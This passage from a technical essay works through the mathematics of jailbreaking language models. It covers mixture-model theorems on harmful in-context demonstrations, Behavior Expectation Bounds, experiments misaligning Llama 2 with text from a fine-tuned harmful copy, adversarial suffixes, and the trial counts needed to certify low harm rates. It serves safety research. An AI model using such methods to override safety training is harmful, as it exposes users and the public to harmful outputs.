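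Suppose the target request has evidence of 10 for the harmful component, and λ is still 0.001. With no demonstrations, the odds are about 22 to 1 in favour of the harmful component, and w is 96%. The theorem's three safe demonstrations, with evidence of exactly 2 each, lower w to 5.2%. In the worst case that leaves a gap of 0.052, about five times the theorem's bound. A fourth demonstration would lower w to 0.7%.

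The missing λ happens to give some protection here, because the theorem requires more safe demonstrations than an ordinary request needs. In this example, three demonstrations are still enough if the target request has evidence of up to about 8.3. The guarantee fails if an attacker can exceed that value, and the theorem sets no limit on what an attacker can do.

Wei and colleagues' experiments include attacks of this kind, in which an optimisation program finds a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. Models that refuse nearly all the bare requests often comply once the string is added. If the string carried no evidence, w would stay at its small prior value and the harmful answers would have to come from the safe component. Adding demonstrations of refusal could then hardly reduce the harmful answers, but in the experiments it does. So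 either the string carries evidence or the refusals change how a component answers, and both contradict the theorem's assumptions.

The requests in the demonstrations can also provide evidence. Harmful requests are probably more common in documents where people answer them, so a harmful request adds to the evidence from a harmful response, which helps an attacker, but offsets the evidence from a refusal, which hinders a defender. If a harmful request has evidence of 1.5 for the harmful component and the refusal after it has evidence of 2 for the safe one, the demonstration moves the log-odds by only 0.5 in the safe direction. If the request had evidence of 3, the demonstration would raise the weight of the harmful component despite the refusal.

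### When demonstrations affect the components

In the proof, the independence assumption keeps the evidence in each demonstration from shrinking as the prompt gets longer, and it keeps the components' own expected harm fixed.

The evidence can shrink if the safe component adapts to earlier demonstrations. For example, a response might be 60 times as likely under the harmful component as under the safe one when it comes first. After one harmful demonstration, the safe component might give similar responses a much higher probability, so that the next one is only twice as likely under the harmful component. The evidence would then fall from 4.1 to 0.7. A demonstration whose evidence is above the floor when tested by itself may therefore fall below it in a longer prompt.

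Zhang and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a redundancy term from the log-odds for each pair of harmful demonstrations. The term is larger when the two are on similar subjects. Suppose each demonstration has evidence of 2 and each pair loses 0.5. The total evidence is then 2 after one demonstration, 3.5 after two, 4.5 after three and 5 after four, and a fifth adds nothing. If λ = 0.001, the harmful component's weight never gets above 13%. The theorem counts every demonstration in full, so it would instead put the model within 0.01 of the harmful component after seven.

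Their formula cannot hold for long prompts if the loss per pair stays constant. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of demonstrations, so under the formula a sixth harmful demonstration in this example would make the model safer. But their measurements support the idea that similar demonstrations have less effect. Their altered-image attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 31% of the time when all the harmful demonstrations came from one category of harm and 46% of the time when the demonstrations came from eight.

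The assumption also keeps R_H and R_S fixed, which matters just as much. Suppose harmful demonstrations raise the safe component's own expected harm from 0.02 to 0.3. By the identity, the model's expected harm is then about 0.3 even if the posterior weight w is zero, so the increase would not show up in w.

Wies and colleagues' softer version of independence lets the joint probability of two neighbouring passages differ from the product of their separate probabilities by a factor of up to 1/c₁ in either direction. If we use this in the proof instead of exact independence, each demonstration can lose up to 2 ln(1/c₁) of its evidence, because in the worst case the factor works against the demonstration under both components. With c₁ = 0.8 the loss is 0.45, which lowers the floor from 2 to 1.55 and raises the theorem's requirement from 7 harmful demonstrations to 8. The probability of any final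 answer under a component can also change by a factor of up to 1/c₁², or 1.56, so a safe component's expected harm could rise from 0.02 to 0.031. If c₁ is below about 0.37, the loss can exceed the floor of 2, and the proof no longer guarantees that demonstrations have any effect.

### When the floor fails

Without an evidence floor, the factor e^(−kΔ) disappears and the theorem doesn't give a number of demonstrations that would be enough. If the evidence in successive demonstrations were 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, each would favour the harmful component, but the total would never reach 4. With λ = 0.001, w would stay below 5.2% however long the prompt became.

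The proof uses only the total evidence, though, so individual demonstrations can fall below the floor. Three harmful demonstrations with evidence of 5, 5 and −4 have the same effect on the weights as three with evidence of 2 each.

Wies and colleagues therefore assume only that the evidence is large on average, over examples drawn from the right task. Some sets of examples will fall below the average by chance, so their result holds only with high probability. Their lemma requires a KL divergence of more than 8 ln(1/(c₁c₂)) between the right task and every other, where c₂ is the minimum probability of a token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, c₂ can be at most 0.00001, so the average evidence per example has to exceed 92 even under perfect independence (c₁ = 1). Part of this requirement compensates for the artificial line breaks between examples, which may be improbable under the right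 task. Wei and colleagues can use a floor of 2 because they assume exact independence and let the requests cancel.

Using the same floor for both kinds of demonstration is also a simplification. No probability exceeds 1, so the evidence in a refusal is at most ln(1/P_H(y | x)), however reliably the safe component refuses. If the harmful component gives that refusal 5% of the time, the limit is 3.0. A long harmful answer can carry far more evidence, because its exact wording may be extremely improbable under the safe component.

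This matters most when a prompt contains both harmful and safe demonstrations, as when a developer includes refusals and an attacker then adds harmful demonstrations. If the attacker adds eight, and the evidence is exactly 2 per demonstration of either kind, the developer needs seven refusals to bring w below 1%. With the theorem's three, w would be 96%. If 2 is only the minimum and there is no maximum, no number of refusals is certain to be enough, because the attacker's eight demonstrations may contain any amount of evidence above 16.

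## Why do Wolf and colleagues argue that partial alignment can always be undone by a prompt?

Wei and colleagues start with demonstrations that already carry evidence for the harmful component. Wolf and colleagues prove that such text must exist for any model with a sufficiently distinct harmful component. However small that component's prior weight λ, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as the component. They conclude that training cannot protect a model against adversarial prompts if it makes a behaviour rare without removing it.

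### What the framework assumes

The framework, called Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores single sentences from −1 to +1 on one kind of behaviour at a time, such as politeness. The model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence. The theorems therefore guarantee a bad next sentence but do not cover what comes after it. Wolf and colleagues note that the framework could score paragraphs instead, with different parameter values.

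The main theorem needs a mixture λ P_H + (1 − λ) P_S in which λ is above zero. It also needs the two components to stay different as the text gets longer. Let the harmful component write n sentences, and compare what each component would write next. The components are β-distinguishable if, for every n,

average of KL(P_H(next sentence | text) ‖ P_S(next sentence | text)) > β

where the average runs over the texts that the harmful component writes. So β is an evidence floor like Wei and colleagues' Δ, but it applies to the average sentence instead of every demonstration.

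Finally, the harmful component's average score must stay at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. As stated, this is a very strong condition, because a harmful component that can follow instructions would presumably score well when asked to copy out a polite letter. The proof uses the condition only for the one prompt it constructs, so a weaker version would be enough.

### The main theorem

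Take a text of n sentences written by the harmful component. Its log-likelihood ratio, harmful over safe, is a sum of n terms, one for each sentence given the sentences before it. Each term is more than β on average, so the sum is more than nβ on average. At least one text must reach the average, and that text is the prompt p:

P_S(p) / P_H(p) < e^(−nβ)

The proof does not need the independence that Wei and colleagues assume, because each term already takes the earlier sentences into account.

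By the lemma derived above, the model's average score is then within 2 × (1 − λ)/λ × e^(−nβ) of the harmful component's. Wolf and colleagues require the likelihood ratio to be at most λε/4, which brings the gap below ε. Solving for n gives a sufficient number of sentences:

n = [ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] / β

Suppose ln(1/λ) is 18, so the harmful component has a prior weight of about 1 in 66 million. With β = 6 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives (18 + 3.0 + 1.4) / 6, or about 3.7, so a prompt of four sentences is enough. If the harmful component's average score is never above −0.8, the model's average after this prompt is below −0.75. Making λ another million times smaller adds only 2.3 sentences to the formula's result.

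An attacker also has to find the prompt. A further theorem shows that most texts sampled from the harmful component work once they are long enough. It assumes that the log-likelihood ratio of n sentences has a variance below nσ², where σ is a second parameter. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the texts then misalign the model if n exceeds both twice the length above and 4σ²/(β²δ). For β = 20 and σ² = 50, which Wolf and colleagues estimated in an experiment, six sentences are enough for 90% of the texts. The attacker still needs something to sample the texts from, and Wolf and colleagues suggest a stand-in for the harmful component, such as a copy of the model fine-tuned to behave badly.

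### Why a small probability of harm is not enough

The abstract of the paper applies the result to any behaviour that a model has a finite probability of showing, "within the limits of this framework". The qualification matters. If P_H is a component with weight λ, then for every text, of any length,

P(text) ≥ λ P_H(text)

The model's probability for a document can therefore be only so far below the harmful component's. The log-ratio of P_H to P over the whole document is at most ln(1/λ), which is 18 in the example, however long the document is.

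A model can be harmful with a fixed probability and still fail this condition. For example, a model that writes a harmful sentence 1% of the time, whatever came before, gives a run of k harmful sentences a probability of at most 0.01^k. As k grows, this falls below any fixed fraction of the probability that a consistently harmful writer would give the same run. No prompt can raise this model's rate of harmful sentences above 1%. It would also be a poor language model, because it ignores its context. The argument has force for real models because they do adapt to what they read, but how far safety training can suppress that adaptation for harmful text is an empirical question, and the theorem assumes an answer to it.

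Wolf and colleagues offer some evidence that models separate good behaviour from bad. They trained a simple classifier to tell desirable statements from undesirable ones using the internal representations of Meta's LLaMA models. Across 100 kinds of behaviour, it was right about 95% of the time on average. From this separation they derive an approximate split of the model's next-token probabilities into a good and a bad part. But the theorem requires a split of the probabilities of whole texts, and a model could easily distinguish bad statements from good ones without being more likely to continue the bad ones.

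### Prefixes, conversations and repeated sampling

Theorems 2 to 4 extend the result to three common safeguards, each of which lengthens the sufficient prompt without removing the danger.

Developers often place instructions of their own before the user's text. In Theorem 2, this protective prefix consists of m sentences drawn from the safe component. Each sentence adds evidence for that component, by at most β′ on average, and the attacker has to outweigh it. With probability 1 − δ over the choice of prefix, it is enough to add

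(β′/β) × m + (σ/β) × √(m/δ) + 1

sentences to the prompt. Using the measured ratios β′/β = 1.5 and σ/β = 0.35, a prefix of ten sentences and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 19.5 extra sentences. The protection grows in proportion to the prefix, so a developer who doubles the prefix makes the attacker roughly double the extra text.

The theorem assumes that the components are distinguishable only after a badly behaved sentence, so the attacker needs the one additional sentence at the end of the formula. The experiments support this. After a neutral prefix, the KL divergence between the two models that stood in for the components was lower than usual, and a single negative sentence brought it back to about 20.

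In a conversation, the model's own replies act like the prefix. If a user directly asks for a racist statement, the model refuses, and the refusal stays in the context as evidence for the safe component. Theorem 3 shows that the user can still succeed by writing enough text to outweigh all the replies. The user can spread this text over many turns, so limiting the length of each message does not by itself prevent the attack. The proof counts every reply against the attacker, although the mixture implies that a reply from the harmful component would help the attacker.

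In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and a scoring program chooses the best. In Theorem 4 the program never makes a mistake, so the user sees a harmful answer only if all n answers come from the harmful component. This happens with probability w^n, where w is the component's posterior weight. Best-of-n sampling therefore adds only ln(n)/β to the sufficient prompt length, or about 0.8 sentences for n = 100 and β = 6.

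Best-of-n sampling can work well against one prompt and usually fail against a slightly longer one. If w is 90%, the chance that 100 answers are all harmful is about 0.003%. Adding one sentence with evidence of 6 raises w to 99.97% and that chance to 97%.

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues relax the requirement that β stay constant. The evidence per sentence can shrink with the length of the text as β/n^η, for any η below 1, because the total still grows without limit. If the n-th sentence carries evidence of 6/√n, the example above needs seven sentences instead of four. The result can fail if the evidence shrinks faster. With 6/n², the total never reaches 10, so a component that starts at odds of e^(−18) stays negligible however long the prompt is.

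### The experiments with Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. To approximate the harmful component, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on undesirable statements from Ethan Perez and colleagues' 2022 data set. The main text reports the results for "agreeableness" and an appendix adds "anti-immigration". A single sentence can express either attitude, which makes them easier to score than something like dangerous technical advice.

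To estimate β and σ, they used the unmodified chat model as the safe component. They generated prompts of various lengths with the harmful copy, sampled 64 short continuations of each prompt from the same copy, and compared the continuations' probabilities under the two models. For agreeableness, the KL divergence stayed above about 20 at every length they tried, so they took β to be 20. The upper limit β′ was about 30 and the variance σ² about 50.

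In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the chat model with text generated by a harmful copy instead of handwritten attacks. They sampled ten prompts of at least ten sentences each, collected 32 responses after each sentence of a prompt, and judged each response by its first sentence. The chat model still gave only positive responses after one sentence of prompting but had largely lost its alignment after about three. A default protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. Over the same sentences, the KL divergence between the harmful copy and the chat model fell towards zero, as expected if the harmful component takes over.

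The two experiments used different harmful copies. The first copy's training text separated statements with line breaks, and the second's used the markers that open and close a user's turn in a Llama 2 chat. Wolf and colleagues chose line breaks for the first experiment because the chat model resisted the resulting prompts and could therefore serve as the safe component. It did not resist the second copy's prompts, although the statements came from the same data set, so the format of the text made the difference.

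If the copy trained with line breaks were a component of the chat model, the inequality above would limit its prior weight to at most e^(−200), or about 10⁻⁸⁷, because ten sentences with a divergence of 20 each add up to 200. The chat model was safe for practical purposes against prompts written by that copy. This is consistent with the theorem, which needs only one suitable harmful component, and the copy trained with chat markers behaved like one. But the β of 20 comes from a pair of models whose harmful member failed to misalign the chat model, so it is a poor guide to how quickly a successful attack works.

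For the successful attack, Wolf and colleagues fitted a straight line to the falling KL divergence. They read ln(1/λ) off the line's starting height and β off its slope. Their ratio was 3, close to the number of sentences the attack took. Wolf and colleagues call the values approximate because the copy is not a true component and the formula behind the fit is only an upper bound.

Suppose the line starts at 18 and falls by 6 with each sentence. The divergences for the first three sentences are then 18, 12 and 6, which add up to 36. For a true component with ln(1/λ) = 18, they could add up to at most 18. The sum is twice the starting height for any line that reaches zero after three sentences, so the fit understates ln(1/λ) by at least half. A true component with ln(1/λ) = 36, whose sentences carry evidence of about 18, 12 and 6, would produce nearly the same curve. In that case, the evidence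 shrinks quickly along the prompt instead of staying constant. Although the attack clearly worked, the agreement between the ratio of 3 and the observed three sentences is therefore weaker support for the theorem than it looks.

### Does alignment training make bad behaviour easier to trigger?

The sufficient length depends on β as well as λ, and training may change both. Wolf and colleagues repeated the second experiment on the pretrained Llama 2, the version before alignment training. Fitting the same kind of line, they found a β of 1 to 2, about five times smaller than for the chat model. They suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of alignment training, may lower the harmful component's weight while making that component easier to distinguish.

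Such a change could shorten the sufficient prompt. Suppose that before training λ is 5% and β is 1.2. With ε = 0.05, the formula gives 6.1 sentences. If training cuts λ to 1 in 66 million but raises β to 6, the length falls to 3.7. A component that has learned to avoid all bad sentences gives very low probability to a text that contains one, so each bad sentence in the prompt is stronger evidence for the bad component.

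Wolf and colleagues leave this as an open conjecture, and the measurements give it limited support. The harmful copy of the pretrained model learned from text with line breaks, while the chat model's harmful copy learned from text with chat markers, so some of the fivefold difference may come from the format. Both values of β also come from the fits criticised above. In practice, the pretrained model gave negative responses after the first sentence, when the chat model gave none. A shorter sufficient prompt length only lowers the upper bound on the length an attacker needs, so it does not show that alignment training made the model easier to misalign.

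### A second impossibility argument

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion without treating the model as a mixture. They divide each prompt into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query, which is the wording around it. An attacker may change the query but not the concept. Each answer is a whole passage rather than a single sentence. The concept alone determines which answers are possible, and the query affects how likely each one is.

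Their first theorem limits the average total variation distance between a pretrained model's answers and the true distribution of answers. If the average is at most 0.01 over all prompts like those in the training data, and 5% of these prompts have a harmful concept, then the average over the harmful ones is at most 0.01 / 0.05, or 0.2. Since the expected harm of the model's answers can differ from that of the true distribution by no more than this distance, a well-trained model must reproduce much of the harm in its data when someone simply asks for it.

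Su and colleagues assume that alignment training makes harmful answers less likely but does not remove them. If a concept has a fixed list of possible answers, the model's output is a list of probabilities that add up to 1, which we can picture as a point in a high-dimensional space. One region of this space contains the points that give harmful answers too much probability. The attacker can move the model's point up to a distance ε by changing the query, and succeeds if the point ends up in that region.

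Let V be the share of the space that lies out of the attacker's reach. Training does not pick points evenly, so let G be the largest factor by which it favours any point in that safe share over an even choice. The probability that the attacker succeeds is then at least

1 − G × V

The probability here is over the models that training might produce. When a concept has many harmful answers, V is tiny. Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers, 600 of them harmful, and a model counts as jailbroken if the harmful ones have a total probability of at least 10%. If all points were equally likely, the harmful total would average 60%, and the chance that it fell below 10% would be less than 10⁻³⁰⁰, even before the attacker changed anything.

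But alignment training is meant to make G large. A model that refuses 95% of the time is in that tiny region, and a training method that reliably produces such models has an enormous G. If 99% of the models it produces are out of the attacker's reach, G × V must be at least 0.99, so the theorem's lower bound on the attacker's success probability is at most 1%. The bound therefore shows that a model is very unlikely to be safe by accident, but not that training fails to make one safe. It also doesn't include prompt length or the number of demonstrations, because the attacker's reach ε is an assumption.

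Su and colleagues propose a change to training, called E-RLHF, that aims for this concentration on safe answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback normally rewards answers that people prefer and penalises the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. The earlier version may answer a harmful request harmfully, and the penalty then pulls the model back towards such answers. E-RLHF replaces the harmful request with a safe version when it computes the earlier model's answers, so the penalty pulls the model towards safe ones. This adds no computation to training. Su and colleagues report that E-RLHF outperformed the standard method on all the alignment problems from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, with no loss on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation.

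*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) gives a different kind of impossibility proof, based on calculus rather than on a mixture or a count of possible answers. It requires one function of the model's input to match one target exactly on harmful inputs and a different target exactly on benign ones. The functions are real-analytic, meaning that near every point they equal their own power series. If two such functions agree on any open region, they agree throughout the connected space around it. A model that matched the first target on all harmful inputs would therefore also match it on benign inputs, so no parameter setting can meet both requirements.

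The proof shows only that a model cannot meet both targets exactly. A steep S-shaped curve is also real-analytic, and it can stay within 0.001 of 0 on one range of inputs and within 0.001 of 1 on another. A model could likewise come very close to both targets, and the proof sets no minimum on the remaining error.

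## When would the mathematics guarantee that harm stays below a limit?

An attacker can use the theorems of Wei and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues to work out how much text is enough to change a model's behaviour. A developer needs the opposite result, a number of demonstrations that cannot push expected harm above a chosen limit. Neither paper derives such a number. The derivation takes only a few lines, because the odds form of Bayes' rule can give upper bounds as well as lower ones, but it needs an evidence ceiling and some other assumptions that are hard to justify.

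### From an evidence ceiling to a safe number of demonstrations

Write logit(x) for ln(x / (1 − x)), the log-odds of a probability x. In the mixture, each part of the prompt adds its evidence to the log-odds of the harmful component. Suppose that no demonstration adds more than B, whatever text comes before it, and that the target request adds nothing. After k demonstrations,

logit(w) ≤ logit(λ) + kB

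The posterior weight w therefore stays at or below a limit ε as long as

k ≤ [logit(ε) − logit(λ)] / B

The numerator of this fraction is how much evidence the demonstrations can add before the guarantee fails, and each adds at most B. If λ is one in a million and ε is 1%, the numerator is 9.2. With B = 2, the fraction is 4.6, so four demonstrations are safe and a fifth might not be.

| Harmful demonstrations | Highest possible w |
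| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.0007% |
| 2 | 0.005% |
| 3 | 0.04% |
| 4 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 6 | 14% |
| 7 | 55% |
| 8 | 90% |

The guarantee is sensitive to small errors. Using seven demonstrations instead of four raises the limit on w from 0.3% to 55%. Underestimating B has the same effect if its true value is 3.5 rather than 2, because four demonstrations with evidence of 3.5 each provide as much total evidence as seven with evidence of 2.

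The target request can also use up the budget. A request with evidence of 10 for the harmful component brings w to 2.2% before the attacker adds any demonstrations. A developer who can't rule out such requests has to subtract the request's highest possible evidence from the budget first.

To get from w to expected harm, we can use the exact identity from earlier. Even if every answer from the harmful component scores 1,

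R_P(p) ≤ R_S(p) + w

R_S(p) is the safe component's expected harm after the whole prompt, and harmful demonstrations may have raised it. A guarantee therefore needs upper limits on λ, B, the evidence in the request, and R_S(p).

The ceiling also limits total variation distance. If the components answer the request the same way with and without demonstrations, then D − N = (w − λ) × (P_H − P_S) for every answer, so TV(D, N) is at most w − λ. In the example, four demonstrations can change the distribution of answers by at most 0.003 in total variation.

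### Why the published theorems do not supply a ceiling

As explained earlier, the evidence floor that Wei and colleagues assume can't establish a safe number of demonstrations. The second half of their lemma limits the model's distance from the safe component, even after a prompt full of harmful demonstrations. But without the missing factor of λ, that limit is above 2 for every prompt that favours the harmful component, so it is vacuous for the prompts a developer worries about.

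Wolf and colleagues keep the factor in their version. If the evidence has a ceiling, their lemma bounds the distance from the safe component by 2 × λ/(1 − λ) × e^(kB). For the example above, this is 4.4% after five demonstrations, twice the exact limit. Their paper contains nearly everything needed for a ceiling, but it doesn't assume that B exists. Its only upper limit on evidence, β′, caps how much a protective prefix can help the developer, not what an attacker's text can do.

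An average would not be enough anyway. Suppose one harmful demonstration in 100 has evidence of 14 and the others have 1.87 each. The average is just under 2, but the one strong demonstration raises w from one in a million to 55% by itself. An attacker who can try 100 candidates will probably find one like it.

Testing can't establish B either. If a developer finds a demonstration with evidence of 5, they know that B is at least 5, but testing any number of weaker demonstrations can't rule out a stronger one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses a similar problem for requests. For each request in a small test set, it estimates the probability that the model's answer shows some harmful behaviour. It then measures how this probability grows from the top 1% of requests to the top 0.1%, and extrapolates to the top 0.001%, or about one request in 100,000. The forecasts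 were accurate for deployments orders of magnitude larger than the test set, though they can be sensitive to which requests are in it. The same method could estimate the strongest demonstration in a large random sample, but an attacker who searches for strong demonstrations may find one far stronger than the forecast.

We can prove a ceiling on each token's evidence if the safe component gives every token a minimum probability, as Wies and colleagues assume for their tasks. The harmful component's probability for a token is at most 1, so the token's evidence is at most the logarithm of 1 over the minimum. With the minimum of at most 0.00001 from the earlier example, this ceiling is at least 11.5 per token, so one token could exceed the whole budget of 9.2. For four demonstrations of 100 tokens each to stay within the budget, the average evidence per token would have to be at most 0.023. The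 harmful component could give a typical token of the attacker's text only about 2.3% more probability than the safe component does.

### Prompt length as a guardrail

Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length may serve as a guardrail. We can test this on the example used above for their main theorem, where ln(1/λ) is 18, the average sentence has evidence of 6, and four sentences are enough to misalign the model. A developer might conclude that three sentences are safe.

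If every sentence has evidence of exactly 6, three sentences bring the odds to 1 to 1, so w is 50%. Two sentences keep w at 0.25%, so the correct guardrail would be two sentences. The theorem gives the length at which misalignment is nearly complete, and the model becomes unsafe somewhat before that.

If 6 is only the average, as in the theorem, there may be no safe length. One sentence with evidence of 21 brings w to 95%, and the theorem's assumptions don't exclude such a sentence. Limiting the number of sentences also does little to limit the evidence in each, since an attacker can write very long sentences.

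The suggestion does hold if there is a ceiling. With B = 6, making λ a million times smaller lets the developer allow 13.8/6, or 2.3, more sentences, which matches the increase in the theorem's sufficient length. But B must stay the same while training reduces λ.

### Safer answers make each demonstration stronger

There is a reason to expect B to rise. If an attacker may use any answer as a demonstration, the ceiling must hold for every harmful answer to every request. Each such answer is then at most e^B times as likely under the harmful component as under the safe one. By the ratio bound derived earlier, the same factor limits expected harm for any request x:

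R_H(x) ≤ e^B × R_S(x)

With B = 2, the harmful component can be at most 7.4 times as harmful as the safe one. If the harmful component has an expected harm of 0.9, the safe component's is at least 0.12, so the model's expected harm is far above a 1% limit before it reads any demonstrations. A low ceiling is therefore incompatible with a safe component that is actually safe, unless the harmful component isn't very harmful.

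The inequality also implies that some harmful answer has evidence of at least ln(R_H/R_S). The next table assumes that the attacker's demonstrations have exactly this much, the most favourable case for the developer. As before, λ is one in a million, the harmful component has an expected harm of 0.9, and the demonstrations don't change how either component answers.

| Safe component's expected harm | Evidence per demonstration | Model's expected harm after one | After two |
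| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 5.2 | 0.52% | 3.3% |
| 0.1% | 6.8 | 0.18% | 40% |
| 0.01% | 9.1 | 0.81% | 89% |
| 0.001% | 11.4 | 7.4% | 90% |

Without demonstrations, the model's expected harm is almost the same as the safe component's, so the model in the last row looks safest in an ordinary test. After one demonstration, it is the most harmful of the four, because its safe component gives harmful answers so rarely that one such answer is strong evidence for the other component. If the safe component never gave harmful answers, a single harmful demonstration would bring w to 100% for any λ above zero.

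Training may also reduce λ. A tenfold cut in λ lowers the log-odds by 2.3 once, whereas a tenfold cut in the safe component's harm adds 2.3 to the evidence in each demonstration. If training does both, the log-odds are unchanged after one demonstration, 2.3 higher after two and 4.6 higher after three. Wolf and colleagues conjecture the same trade-off, that alignment training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger. Here, though, part of it follows from the definitions, because if the components differ greatly in harm, some answers must be strong evidence for one component over the other.

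A ceiling as low as 2 is therefore plausible only if something, such as a filter on users' examples, keeps the strongest harmful answers out of the prompt. The filter would have to catch every strong demonstration, including ones written to get past it.

### How many trials would establish λ?

Even if such a filter works and B is 2, the developer still has to show that λ is small. The obvious method is to give the model harmful requests without demonstrations and count the harmful answers.

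If there are none, the rate is not necessarily zero. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply a standard method for this problem, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to language models. In its one-sided form, n independent trials without a harmful answer give an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of trials. It is 13.9% for 20 trials and 0.6% for 500. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports the 13.9% limit for a check in which an evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 components, and restricts the result to components like those in the check.

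With a prior weight of 0.6%, the budget for keeping w below 1% is only 0.5. One demonstration with evidence of 2 could raise w to 4.3%, so 500 clean trials aren't enough to guarantee that w stays below 1% after even one such demonstration. The table gives the approximate number of clean trials needed for B = 2 and ε = 1%, if we take the measured rate of harmful answers as λ.

| Demonstrations to certify | Clean trials needed |
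| --- | --- |
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 2,200 |
| 2 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 120,000 |
| 4 | 880,000 |
| 5 | 6.5 million |

Each additional demonstration multiplies the number of trials needed by e^B, which is about 7.4 when B = 2. If B were 4, the factor would be about 55, and certifying four demonstrations would take about 2.6 billion trials.

Is the measured rate a fair substitute for λ? It is if demonstrations don't change how either component answers. They then multiply the weight of the harmful component, relative to the safe one, by at most e^(kB), and so they can multiply the odds of a harmful answer by at most the same factor:

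logit(R_D) ≤ logit(R_N) + kB

This limits expected harm directly, and the developer never has to work out which component a harmful answer came from.

If the components do react to demonstrations, the substitute can fail badly. For example, a harmful component with a weight of 10% might give no harmful answers until the prompt contains a harmful demonstration, and then always comply with harmful requests. Every trial without demonstrations would be clean, however many were run, yet the model's expected harm would be at least 10% from the first harmful demonstration on. Trials with demonstrations could reveal this, but their result would apply only to the prompts tested.

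The measured risk also depends on the test conditions. Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to one prompt at two temperatures, a setting that controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. They found no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, report that even ordinary rewording, with no attempt at an attack, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A user could therefore accidentally cause a hundredfold increase, which amounts to evidence of 4.6, half the budget in the first example.

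Angell and colleagues also use importance sampling to measure low rates of harmful answers with fewer trials. They add a vector to the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, then sample answers from it. They weight each harmful answer by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, so answers that only the unsafe version would give count for little. This method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

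That would greatly reduce the 880,000 trials a developer would otherwise need, but it gives an estimate, not an upper limit. If the original model has some harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never gives, the samples will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into the unsafe version at each token. With equal shares, the ratio can't exceed 2 for any one token, but it can reach 2¹⁰⁰ over 100 tokens, so the mixing doesn't give a useful guarantee. Their comparison runs also use only 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to check estimates near one in a million.

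### Refusals as counter-evidence

A developer can enlarge the budget by placing refusals in the prompt. If there are m of them and each has evidence of at least Δ for the safe component, the limit becomes

logit(w) ≤ logit(λ) + kB − mΔ

The developer needs a lower bound on the effect of each of their own demonstrations and an upper bound on the effect of each of the attacker's. If these bounds are 2 and 6, the original budget of 9.2 covers only one harmful demonstration, and the developer must add eight refusals to cover four.

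The floor matters because weak refusals may barely lower the risk. In their analysis of safe demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues require only that each response be less likely under the harmful component than under the safe one. This is enough to prove that safe demonstrations lower the risk, but not to show by how much. If each refusal is 99% as likely under the harmful component as under the safe one, 100 refusals provide total evidence of about 1, which is half the evidence from a single harmful demonstration that adds 2.

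Wei and colleagues tested refusals against harmful demonstrations on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. They put the refusals first, where a developer's would be, and the harmful demonstrations after them. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Harmful demonstrations | No refusals | One refusal | Two refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 45% | 38% | 36% |
| 10 | 87% | 59% | 56% |

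If each refusal carried a fixed amount of evidence and the success rate followed w, the first refusal would lower the log-odds by the same amount in every row. Instead, it lowers them by 1.4, 0.3 and 1.5, and the second refusal lowers them by a further 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. Some of this unevenness may come from rounding and from averaging over requests that start at different odds. But a developer who measured the first refusal's effect against one harmful demonstration, and expected the same effect from each later refusal, would have considerably overestimated the protection.

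The formula also puts all evidence on a single scale, from safe to harmful. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) tests whether this is right by mixing examples of compliance with harmless requests and examples of compliance with harmful ones. A model might treat both kinds as evidence that it should comply with whatever the user asks. If so, even harmless examples could use up part of the budget. Or the model might infer more specifically whether it should answer harmful requests. If so, the same number of examples could have quite different effects depending on their content.

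### One answer and many

All these limits apply to a single answer, but an attacker who needs only one success can send the same prompt many times. If each answer independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 1,000 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

To keep the chance of any harmful answer in 1,000 attempts below 1%, the developer has to limit the risk per answer to about 0.001%. If λ is one in a million, B = 2, and harmful answers come only from the harmful component, this reduces the safe number of demonstrations from four to one. In general, allowing for n attempts lowers the safe number by about ln(n)/B. Similarly, in Wolf and colleagues' theorem, best-of-n sampling means the attacker needs ln(n)/β extra sentences.

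Angell and colleagues tested how sampling repeated answers to the same request affects the chance of getting a harmful one. They gave five small, safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always picking the most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, which had the lowest rates, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

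A request with a harm rate of one in a million has only a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer within 10,000 samples. Most requests to Llama-3.1-8B must therefore have had much higher rates, even without demonstrations. The examples above assume a prior weight of one in a million, which is optimistic for models like these.

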